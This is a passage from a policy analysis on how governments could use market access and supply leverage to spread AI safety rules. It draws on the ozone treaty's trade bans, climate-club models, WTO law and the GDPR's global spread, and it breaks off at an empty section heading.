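# Using market access to recruit allies into shared AI safety rules

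## How access to a market can change other countries' rules

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems sell them almost everywhere, but a national safety law binds developers and data centres inside that country's borders, not developers abroad. People in that country may still use a foreign developer's system over the internet, and may suffer if someone misuses it elsewhere. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, concluded that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks of AI even within the state that adopts it.

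A strict rule can also hurt the country that passes it. A developer that has to test its systems, write reports and wait for approval may lose customers to a foreign rival that does none of this. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness, and thought this pressure might grow as the technology improved.

Economists call this general pattern free-riding, because each country gains from the restraint of others and would rather not restrain itself. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models the problem for greenhouse gases. In the simplest version of the model, a country acting alone ignores the damage its emissions do to others, so it sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions multiplied by its own share of world output. With ten countries of equal size, the average price is a tenth of the level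 that would be best for all ten together. That figure does not carry over to AI, because an unsafe system may well hurt its developer's own customers first, which probably gives a country more reason to regulate AI alone than to cut emissions alone. But a country acting alone would still ignore the harm that falls abroad.

A government can use market access as leverage by making entry to its market, or supply of a product that others need, depend on accepting a rule. Refusing the rule then means losing access to that market or product.

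### Pressure from buyers and pressure from suppliers

Buyer-side leverage comes from a large market that foreign sellers want to enter, while supplier-side leverage comes from control of a product that others need, such as nuclear fuel or AI chips. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models the two as threats not to buy and threats not to sell. A threat not to buy is weak if the seller can find other customers without cutting its price much, and a threat not to sell is weak if the buyer can find or make a close substitute.

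A country's size matters most when its leverage comes from buying. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study of British AI policy, rates EU rules as more likely to spread abroad than British ones because the EU's market is larger. A small country can have great leverage as a supplier if it makes the right input. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) describe this as an input that many industries use, that adds a lot of value for them, and that has poor substitutes. They also find that a state gains power by combining threats, so that a target that breaks one rule loses several relationships at once.

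In AI, threatening not to buy and threatening not to sell tend to put pressure on different targets. The first mostly affects developers already near the front, because they have something to sell. Countries trying to catch up, or just to run AI services at home, are among those vulnerable to the second, because they lack something they need, such as chips. The two groups overlap a lot, since leading developers need chips too, but a government that can make only one of these threats won't be able to pressure some targets.

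### What a safety requirement would ask

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as general-purpose models, trained on broad data, that are capable enough to threaten public safety. Neither definition gives regulators anything to measure, so lawmakers have used the amount of training computation as a stand-in. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and US Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds become outdated quickly, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends adjusting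 them and adding other measures.

A binding safety requirement is a legal duty on the developer, backed by penalties. Main developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks, which define capability levels that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. Companies can rewrite these frameworks themselves, which they cannot do with a statute.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists what the statute might contain: risk assessments and official approval before a large training run, usage reports, audits of data centres, information-security standards, and independent evaluation during training. Mandatory outside audits are the contested item. Customers and insurers might push developers towards audits without any law, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents a legal mandate as a hedge in case they do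 not, for instance because developers don't have to pay for harm to third parties. It also acknowledges that a mandate could burden developers without a matching gain in safety.

A government that makes market access conditional on other countries' rules has to decide whether a foreign law is good enough, so the law's wording matters. The test for reporting duties in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is whether the law specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, how long the developer has to file it, and what happens if the developer fails to report. Two countries can both require "incident reporting" and differ on all four.

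### Three routes across a border

A rule can spread through the decisions of firms alone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two such decisions. When a large market tightens its rules, a multinational firm first decides whether that market is still worth serving. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a non-compliant version for other countries. It will often choose a single version if making two would mean changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. The spread of EU rules in this way is called the de facto Brussels effect.

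How far market access spreads a safety rule depends on what the rule requires. If a developer must test a model before release or train it differently, and it sells the same model worldwide, users in other countries benefit too. A requirement to send incident reports to a particular regulator does not spread this way. Neither kind of rule applies to a developer that never sells in the regulated market.

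Governments may also copy the law, some because they think it is a good one or because the original regulator promotes it in international bodies. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) also describes a commercial motive. Exporters that already meet the strict standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors, who have so far avoided the expense. Once the law is copied, a local regulator can enforce the rule instead of relying on firms to comply voluntarily, but a later government can repeal it.

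The remaining route is a bargain between governments, in which one accepts a rule to keep market access for its firms or to secure a supply. Siegmann and Anderljung call this conditionality. Bradford distinguishes it sharply from the market process, in which firms adjust without being threatened, often reluctantly, because leaving would cost them more than complying. Conditionality is the most demanding route for both sides, because the outsider has to change its law and the state that sets the condition has to check compliance and be ready to shut out a trading partner.

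### When joining pays

Clayton and colleagues start from the point that a foreign government or firm has to prefer compliance to its alternative, since the state making the demand usually has no legal authority over it. They call this the participation constraint. A simple version says that an outsider joins if

p·L + B > C + G

where

- p is the chance that the other side really does exclude it,
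- L is the loss it would suffer from exclusion,
- B is the value of benefits that only members receive,
- C is the cost of compliance,
- G is the gain from staying free of the rule, such as customers won from slower, compliant rivals.

A member receives B and bears C, while an outsider keeps G but expects to lose p·L. Joining is better when B − C exceeds G − p·L, which rearranges to the inequality above. B does not include the general reduction in risk that a good safety regime brings, since outsiders enjoy it too, so a regime can be worth having for everyone and still attract nobody. Nordhaus's answer is a club, a group of states that keep certain benefits for members who follow common rules. One of his conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. If exclusion hurts the members badly, p falls.

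In an invented example with arbitrary units, p = 0.8, L = 10, B = 1, C = 4 and G = 3. The left side is 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 and the right side is 4 + 3 = 7, so joining is the better choice. If another supplier appears and halves L to 5, the left side drops to 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 and staying out becomes better.

Tougher threats would not be enough in the second case, because the left side would reach only 6 even if exclusion were certain. The government setting the condition would have to offer more or ask for less. Either raising B above 3 or cutting C below 2 would be enough. In the first case, joining remains the better choice as long as the outsider puts the chance of exclusion above 60%.

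Real negotiators do not know these numbers. Shortly before Donald Trump's second term, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment wrote about exports of American AI technology that a government that underrates its leverage gives away a major technology for small concessions, while one that overrates it loses the deal, the market share and some goodwill. The calculation also treats a state as a single decision-maker, when the ministry that signs, the firms that pay C and the firms that would suffer L may be three different parties with unequal influence.

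L also changes over time. A state or firm's outside option is what it can still do or buy after refusing, and it can improve that option in advance. In the 2025 model, targets that foresee a cut-off move production home before it happens, which weakens the threat. Promises of benefits have a milder effect, because they make joining more attractive without making refusal more dangerous. A government that relies on a large L may therefore see it shrink each year, while one that relies on B has to keep providing the benefits.

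L also depends on how many other countries take part. In the invented example, suppose the original loss of 10 comes from ten equal markets worth 1 each. If seven of them would shut the outsider out, staying out is worth 7 and joining is worth 6.6. If an eighth would too, joining is worth 7.4 and staying out is still worth 7. Every country therefore prefers to be out until participation reaches a tipping point, and to be in after that.

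*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which players voted on whether to link trade to contributions to a shared good. Under one procedure, a single vote in favour put everybody into the linked game. Under the other, the link took effect only if a majority voted for it, enough to pass the tipping point. Groups that needed a majority tried linkage less often than single-vote groups, but they succeeded more often when they tried it and did better overall, especially where the gains from trade were relatively small. The underlying model assumes identical countries, whereas a few states host nearly all the leading AI developers. Still, the result is a reason to gather partners before announcing a penalty.

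### Five kinds of defection

Defection means refusing, leaving or evading the shared rule, or only pretending to follow it. Its five forms are leaving the market, selling a separate version, switching suppliers, retaliating, and signing without enforcing.

A firm can legally respond to a new rule by leaving the market or by selling a separate version there. It leaves when the rule cuts its sales or margins in that market so much that staying is no longer worthwhile, which may be an easy decision for a developer that earns most of its money at home. Selling a separate version is less drastic. The firm complies where it must and carries on as before elsewhere, so the regulating country gets its safer product but the rule doesn't spread to other countries.

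When a supplier cuts off a buyer to put pressure on it, the buyer can switch to a competitor or build its own industry. The original supplier then loses revenue and influence over that buyer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters of freer American AI exports worry that controls will speed up the growth of supply chains that do not depend on the United States.

Countries shut out of a market can retaliate, which harms the state that excluded them. Nordhaus's analysis assumes that countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club, but Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise lacks credibility. In their model, when retaliation is banned, joining can be the best choice whatever other countries do. When outsiders can retaliate, this is never the case. Either staying out is always better for each country individually, or joining is better only once enough others have joined.

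A state that signs but doesn't enforce the rules keeps the benefits of membership, avoids exclusion and spares its developers the cost of complying. Whether this is tempting depends on the chance of detection, q. If detection brings the same treatment as open refusal, complying is better than cheating only when q × (p·L + B) exceeds C + G. With the first set of invented numbers, q has to be above 7/9, or about 78%. A threat strong enough to make a country join may therefore be too weak to make it comply, unless inspection is very good. Ho and colleagues add that in high-stakes agreements, fear that others will cheat secretly can keep states from joining, and that some states will resist inspections because inspectors might pass secrets to their rivals.

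## The ozone treaty's trade bans on non-members

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has joined. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a brief written for negotiators of a plastics treaty, credits the trade rules with this universal membership. But members also offered newcomers money and extra time, and the cost of giving up the chemicals fell quickly.

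The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A tonne of a given chemical does the same damage wherever it escapes, so each country had a reason to leave the cuts to others. Companies could also move production to a non-member and export from there. The 1987 treaty required rich members to halve their CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by 1998, and members later agreed that these countries would phase out CFCs completely by the end of 1995.

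### What Article 4 banned

Article 4 of the treaty governs trade with non-members. Its bans came in stages, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) and the amended text in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*.

| Trade with non-members | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Imports of the main CFCs and halons | Ban from 1 January 1990 |
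| Exports of the main CFCs and halons | Ban from 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of listed products containing them, such as refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners and aerosols | List in force in May 1992, ban due within a year |
| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics | Members decided in 1993 not to go ahead |
| Trade in chemicals that later amendments added | Further bans, starting between 1993 and 2004 for the main groups |

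The bans use members' leverage as buyers of imports and suppliers of exports. UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces the original wording, under which the export ban applied only to developing-country members. Rich exporters instead faced an accounting rule. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A tonne that a Japanese company sold to a non-member would then count against Japan's own allowance, so exporting countries had a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments extended the outright export ban to all members.

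A country can avoid the bans without joining if it obeys the treaty, reports its data, and gets the members to confirm that it complies. A member that fails to ratify an amendment can still face bans, because it counts as a non-member for the chemicals that the amendment added.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply, and rich members could produce up to 15% above their own limits, partly to supply these countries. A poor country that wanted to keep using CFCs for a while therefore had a good reason to join, since members would be allowed to sell them only to other members.

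### Who joined, and why

The treaty took effect in January 1989. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the members' London meeting in 1990. Membership then grew fast, reaching 163 by September 1997. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people together, and none made or used much of the chemicals. East Timor was the last to ratify, in September 2009, bringing membership to 196.

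The OECD study mentions several countries that joined because of the trade rules, but describes only South Korea in detail. A threat to stop selling CFCs to South Korea would have been weak, because its own factories supplied 36% of its consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have supplied all of it. The aid on offer also looked much smaller than the cost of switching. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992.

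Members never adopted the ban that would have covered most of those electronics. Article 4 only required them to determine by 1994 whether they could ban goods made with CFCs. In 1993 the treaty's technical panel reported that CFC solvents left no detectable trace in electronics, and that checking such goods would cost far more than it was worth. By the time members dropped the idea, South Korea had already joined. The threat probably worked partly because nobody yet knew that members couldn't carry it out.

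China and India had huge home markets and could have become self-sufficient, so they had less to fear from a trade ban. Both made clear that they would join only if they got enough money. In response, members created the Multilateral Fund at the London meeting to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. They set its budget at $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover China and India, followed by $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99.

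Timing is the best evidence that the Fund mattered. The 1987 text already contained the trade bans and the ten-year delay, yet most developing countries stayed out until the treaty also offered money. But the Fund also led some countries to rush to acquire factories for the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation, and it turned each tightening of the rules into a negotiation about payment.

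Trade bans can't explain why the founding members joined, because there was not yet a group of members to shut anyone out. The rich countries that negotiated the treaty were the main producers and users of ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1986 the United States, the European Community and Japan consumed 842,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. That was almost three-quarters of the total for the 20 countries and regions in the OECD's figures. These governments had domestic reasons to act. One estimate was that the treaty and its early amendments would prevent about 6,500 skin cancer cases per million Americans in 2100, compared with a rate at the time of about 2,000 per million. Once these large markets had joined, losing trade with them became a serious penalty for other countries.

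Cheaper substitutes also explain some of the success. American industries argued in 1987 that no affordable alternatives existed, although DuPont, a major CFC producer, had announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Many of the replacements were better than the originals. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by changing its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. Cheaper substitutes explain more about the countries that joined late, or moved faster than the rules required, than about those that signed when the costs still looked high.

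China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991 as the market changed, before the treaty required anything of Chinese manufacturers. The firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from non-members did not apply until 1993, so it can have contributed to the fall only if people acted in anticipation of it. The experience helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years.

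The OECD concluded that nobody can separate the effects of the trade bans from those of the other incentives. Still, the order of events suggests that the bans put pressure on exporters such as South Korea, and the Fund brought in the two largest developing countries. That seems to have left the market outside the treaty so small that staying out made little sense for any other country. Members had to pay to reach this point, which is the tipping point in the joining calculation.

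### Trade agreements and the later amendments

In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (2023), Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman tested a related idea, that countries ratify sooner when they have more trade at stake. They used a World Bank database of regional trade agreements, 44 of which required the parties to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The first of these, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

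They counted the trade agreements and ozone clauses that each country had accepted by each year. They then estimated how each additional agreement or clause changed the chance that a country would ratify an amendment that year, if it had not already done so. A Cox model compares countries with one another, adjusting for region, income and development status, while a Poisson model compares each country with itself over time. The ranges below run between the two models' estimates.

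| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying, per extra trade agreement | Increase per extra ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These ranges are wide, and judging by the standard errors, none of the Cox estimates for ozone clauses in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) differs clearly from zero. The result for clauses therefore depends on the Poisson model, which can produce a positive estimate even if the agreements do nothing. The model compares each country with itself. A country leaves the data once it ratifies, so ratification always falls in its last year, when its running count of agreements is highest. Controls for each calendar year remove only part of the problem.

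Lundberg and colleagues left out the original 1987 treaty because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement contained an ozone clause. Their results therefore don't directly test Article 4, but they suggest that governments with more trade partners dealt with the amendments sooner.

The evidence on behaviour after ratification is stronger. Researchers compared countries' use of the chemicals in the three years before and after signing a trade agreement. Relative to the treaty's limits, CFC use rose after ordinary agreements, though it stayed below the limits on average, and fell after agreements with an ozone clause. With controls for changes common to all countries in a given year, the rise after ordinary agreements became too small to distinguish from zero, but the effect of the clauses remained. Clauses that allowed formal disputes worked no better than those that did not,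 perhaps because most countries were already complying.

The treaty's members have been much gentler with members that break the rules than with non-members. They can suspend a member, which would end its trade privileges, but as of 2022 they had never done so. When Russia, a large producer, missed its deadlines in 1996, the other members recommended international funding to help it close its factories. By 1997, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year. More recently, researchers have found evidence that China increased its production of a banned CFC, in breach of its commitments.

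### What a tariff can buy in a climate club

Nordhaus applied the idea of a trade penalty to greenhouse gases, where the obligation is far more expensive. Members of his proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each country could reach through a tax or tradable permits. They would then put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, whereas Article 4 targeted only the harmful chemicals and the goods connected with them.

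He considered recruiting members with a tariff based on the emissions from making each product, but rejected the idea because it would reach too few of a country's emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a border charge on electricity would give it almost no reason to clean up its coal plants.

A small general tariff also tends to raise the income of the countries that impose it, because it pushes down the prices that foreign sellers receive. Members therefore have no reason to avoid imposing one if outsiders don't retaliate.

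The model divides the world into 15 regions and looks for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change. If other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide and there is no tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year from other countries' cuts by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, staying out costs the United States $8.6 billion a year, while joining brings in $35.5 billion, mostly because it can tax imports from the remaining outsiders.

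Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%, which makes 44 combinations. With no tariff, no region joined at any price.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 2% or more brings in every region; at 1%, six stay out |
| $50 | 36% | 5% or more achieves over 90% of the possible gains; at 6%, two regions stay out |
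| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

A small penalty can support only an inexpensive obligation. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the carbon price, while the damage from a given tariff stays the same. In the American example, joining without a tariff has a net cost of $8.2 billion a year at $25 a tonne. If the same countries took part and the price and the estimated harm per tonne both rose to $100, that cost would be about 16 times as large, or $131 billion. The 4% tariff would offset only $52 billion of that.

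Demanding too much can also reduce what a club achieves. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club demanded a price of $100 than when it demanded $50, because so few regions joined the stricter club that its tariff hardly hurt those outside it. Proposals to copy the design for AI safety rules face the same risk.

Canada joined in 88% of the cases with a tariff, the European Union in 83%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Countries with carbon-heavy economies pay more to comply, and those that trade little lose less by refusing.

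A later model, in *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021), follows the decision over time. It shows that tariffs can achieve governments' climate goals when combined with rapid progress in low-carbon technology. Cheaper technology lowers the cost of joining, as CFC substitutes did for the ozone treaty. But *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model follows a single representative country and takes the share of the world inside the club as given, so it cannot show which countries would join or leave over time.

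In Zhu and colleagues' model, regions can join and leave coalitions, and coalitions shrink as the planet warms because the gains from free-riding grow faster than the gains from membership. In their simulations, sharing technology among members kept coalitions larger than sanctions did.

Payments between members can also hold a club together, but Nordhaus left them out of his model, arguing that they invite endless bargaining. If three countries agree to split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can do better by proposing 110 each and leaving 80 for the third. The Multilateral Fund shows that payments need not wreck a treaty, and some theory now supports this. In the model of Dutta and Mateen (2025), a club without payments has at most three members, while one in which members and non-members can all contribute payments can include every country.

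### When trade law allows the penalty

Two rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, conflict with the ozone treaty's trade bans. A WTO member must treat like products from all other members the same at its border, and it may not ban imports or exports. A country inside the WTO but outside the ozone treaty could have complained under both rules. None did, and fewer countries were able to as the treaty's membership grew.

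If a country had challenged the bans, the case would have depended on Article XX of the GATT, which lists exceptions. It permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. In either case, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as disguised protection for local industry.

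Earlier WTO panels had ruled that a measure was not "necessary" if a reasonably available alternative would interfere less with trade, and a challenger could have argued that aid was such an alternative. In the bans' defense, the OECD pointed to the scientific assessments behind the treaty, the international agreement on the need to act, and the exemption for non-members that comply. Because of that exemption, the bans depend on what a country does, not only on whether it has signed.

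de Anzizu takes the view that WTO rules allow treaties to restrict trade with outsiders if the restrictions mirror those among members. Article 4 did not mirror them exactly. In the early 1990s members could still buy CFCs from one another, within their limits, when they could no longer buy them from a non-complying outsider.

Rules about how a foreign factory makes its goods are harder to defend than rules about what the goods contain. The OECD noted that a ban on products made with, but not containing, CFCs would have raised this issue, so the part of Article 4 that worried South Korea most was also the most exposed to legal challenge. Nordhaus's tariff is even more exposed because it isn't tied to the individual product. He thought it unwise to fit the tariff into the existing exceptions, and proposed amending trade law to permit it and forbid retaliation. He also warned that such a scheme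 could endanger the open trading system, and that governments should not use it for every worthy cause.

*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a version with different terms for different countries. Developing countries with low emissions could join with a later net-zero target of 2055, and would face lower tariffs if they stayed out. Funds for developing countries would be open only to members. The largest emitters would get no concessions on dates or tariffs. These distinctions may help justify the tariffs under Article XX, which forbids arbitrary discrimination only between countries in the same conditions.

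## How European Union product and data rules spread abroad

The ozone treaty threatened countries with trade bans, while the European Union (EU) usually puts its conditions on companies. Companies must follow EU rules when they sell in its market, but foreign governments can keep their own laws. The rules often spread abroad anyway. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and argued that other states and international institutions can do little to constrain it. She expanded the argument into a book in 2020.

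The best-known digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Some of the largest American technology companies extended parts of it to users worldwide, and other governments passed similar laws. But most of the popular American websites either limited the new rights to Europeans or offered few of them to anyone.

### Bradford's five conditions

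*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions, all of which a rule must meet to become global through the market alone.

The influence of EU rules on a foreign firm depends on how much the firm relies on the EU market and whether it could sell elsewhere. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sell a lot of cars in Europe, but had hardly any effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost none there.

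To spread its rules abroad, a government needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff to write detailed rules and the power to punish firms that break them. Many fast-growing economies have large consumer markets but do not yet have these institutions. The EU has strong powers over trade and competition, but its member states have kept control of energy policy and corporate tax.

A firm that meets the strictest rule will often satisfy the laxer ones, so the strictest regulator sets the global standard. Until the 1980s, that regulator was often the United States. The EU later took over in consumer and environmental protection, partly because it is more willing to act before a risk can be quantified, and partly because it found it easier to raise standards in lax member states than to lower them in strict ones. Where members disagree, as they do on corporate tax, the EU has no strict common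 rule to spread.

Consumers rarely leave Europe to escape a product rule, so a company has to sell them a compliant product or give up the sale. An EU tax on financial transactions would be easier to avoid, because traders could take their business to another financial centre.

Whether firms follow an EU rule outside Europe depends on whether they can cheaply split their products or processes by region. The other four conditions only let the EU control what firms do in Europe. Bradford gives the example of Dow Chemical, which announced that all its production would meet EU chemical rules. Some American farmers grow only those genetically modified varieties that the EU has approved, because keeping other varieties separate from the field to the ship is expensive. Minimum wages are easy to split, as are DVDs, which film distributors already code by region.

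Firms can also find ways to split products that once seemed indivisible. Bradford acknowledged that strict rules give companies a reason to develop the technology to do this. In 2014 the article used Google's data handling as an example of a technically hard case, and the GDPR later tested that idea.

### Market pull, legal reach and imitation

In *EU AI Act*, Graham Greenleaf distinguishes four ways in which EU rules spread abroad. EU law may apply directly to foreign firms, foreign legislatures may copy it, companies may adopt it where no law requires them to, and governments may write it into international agreements or technical standards. People often call all of these the "Brussels effect." Bradford's de facto Brussels effect refers only to voluntary adoption by companies. The de jure Brussels effect refers to the copying of laws, which Greenleaf regards as one of the most significant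 ways in which the GDPR has spread.

Direct application is a form of extraterritorial control, meaning a national rule applied to foreign firms acting outside that nation's territory. The GDPR covers a foreign website that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. It also covers a company based in the EU when it handles the data of people elsewhere. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that the law therefore doesn't cover a website outside the EU dealing with a user outside the EU. Evidence of market pull has to come from this case, because in the others the company is already legally required to comply.

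Some of Bradford's examples seem to involve legal compulsion rather than voluntary adoption of European standards. The EU decided in 2008 that airlines would need emission permits for every flight to or from a European airport, covering the whole journey. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occur in EU airspace. Bradford classes this as a rule that airlines cannot apply to Europe alone for technical reasons, but the law itself required permits for emissions outside Europe, such as those over Canada.

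The airline rule also met more resistance than Bradford's theory would suggest. In 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part, and the US Congress moved to let the American government do the same. The EU then suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. Foreign governments had clear grounds to object because the EU was charging for emissions in their own airspace. They have less to object to when a company changes its products voluntarily.

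### What companies did about the GDPR

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, including the rights to see, correct and delete it and to move it to another service. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to collect it. Before 2018 the maximum fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the member state. The GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

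Companies could offer the same rights everywhere, write a separate policy for Europe, or publish one policy that limited some rights to Europeans. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) describes most of the cases below. The Microsoft entry comes from an announcement in which the company also reported that more than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects (Microsoft, 2018).

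| Company | What users outside the EU received |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | The main GDPR rights, for all consumer customers |
| Google and Facebook | Essentially the same new privacy policy as European users |
| Amazon | The old policy on its American site, with a new one on its European sites |
| WhatsApp | The old policy on its American site, with a new one on its German site |
| Pinterest | The same text as Europeans, with certain rights limited to European users |
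| Airbnb | Deletion of data on request in April 2018, but only "in certain jurisdictions" from January 2019 |

Facebook had owned WhatsApp since 2014, so a single corporate group chose both a uniform policy and a split one.

Facebook's offer was also weaker than it looked. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had promised to apply the GDPR globally "in spirit". The company's members outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them all under the law. But according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, the company confirmed in April 2018 that it would move 1.5 billion members in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to contracts under American law. It said everyone would get the same privacy controls, but the members it moved could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue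 in Irish courts. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change and gave a similar assurance.

A voluntary promise still has some legal force, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. But the commission cannot stop the company from rewriting the policy, as Airbnb did.

Some users outside Europe wanted these rights. Microsoft counted about 2 million Americans using its privacy dashboard between May and September 2018, more than in any other country. The count doesn't show how many of them would have paid for privacy tools or changed companies to get them.

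### How far the rules spread

Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 357 popular American websites run from outside the EU and 336 European websites from November 2017 to October 2019. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, the American sites added almost 20% new text on average, far more than at any other time in the study. This figure overstates the change because much of the new text did not benefit Americans.

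Coders compared the April and October 2018 policies of 150 American and 96 European sites with nine GDPR requirements. The European sites' policies met an average of 1.57 requirements in April and 6.13 in October. In October, the American sites' policies met an average of 2.98 for European visitors and 1.23 for Americans. Ten of the 150 American sites promised Americans more than half of the requirements, while 52 promised that much to Europeans. Writing in ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google and Facebook outliers.

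*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) suggests that EU privacy rules have spread to the United States. It compared the privacy policies that firms showed to American and European users, and 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. The sample was 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. Many of the firms had changed their American policies in line with the GDPR, for instance by letting users request copies of their data.

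The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites also treated Americans and Europeans alike, but at least 82 of those 92 promised to meet no more than four of the nine requirements for either group. A single policy for everyone can mean that a firm gave GDPR rights to all its users or to none of them. Davis noted in the interview that many American policies still did not reflect the GDPR, and that compliance was imperfect even in Europe.

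The researchers disagree more about why firms extend the rules. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found a pattern consistent with Bradford's theory that firms do so because running different standards within one firm is costly. They found no support for the idea that firms feared EU sanctions if a European happened to use the American site. The strongest predictor was a physical presence in the EU, which suggests that lawyers and compliance staff carry rules from one office to another. Maria Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, gives a small example of people spreading rules in a similar way, recalling regular trips to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws.

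Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. If running two systems were expensive, small sites should have been the most likely to use one policy for everyone, since they have fewer users to spread the expense over, but large sites were more likely to do so. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to use one policy. Among otherwise similar sites with about 22 million monthly visits, the estimated chance of a uniform, stronger policy was about 81% for a dating site and 24% for an online shop. This suggests that some companies were using privacy to attract customers who cared about it. Frankenreiter also suggests that giants such as Google may have hoped to prevent regulation at home. With only 70 sites, these explanations are tentative, but the number of firms that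 treated Europeans separately is strong evidence that the costs of doing so were manageable.

Privacy policies reflect only part of what the GDPR changed. A company can check where a user lives before it agrees to delete data, but a change to how its website works is harder to confine to one region. Peukert and colleagues studied how websites changed by recording how often more than 110,000 of them contacted outside technology firms, such as advertising and analytics providers, from May 2017 to November 2018. Sites both inside and outside the GDPR's legal reach reduced these contacts when it took effect.

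The evidence for market pull here is suggestive but has weaknesses. The total number of outside firms fell at once but then resumed rising at its earlier rate, although the fall in tracking cookies from outside firms lasted. Many website owners outside the EU could not be sure whether the GDPR applied to them, so some may have changed their sites out of legal caution. Neither study had a group of websites that was clearly unaffected by the law, so it is hard to rule out other causes.

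### Adequacy decisions and Japan's negotiation

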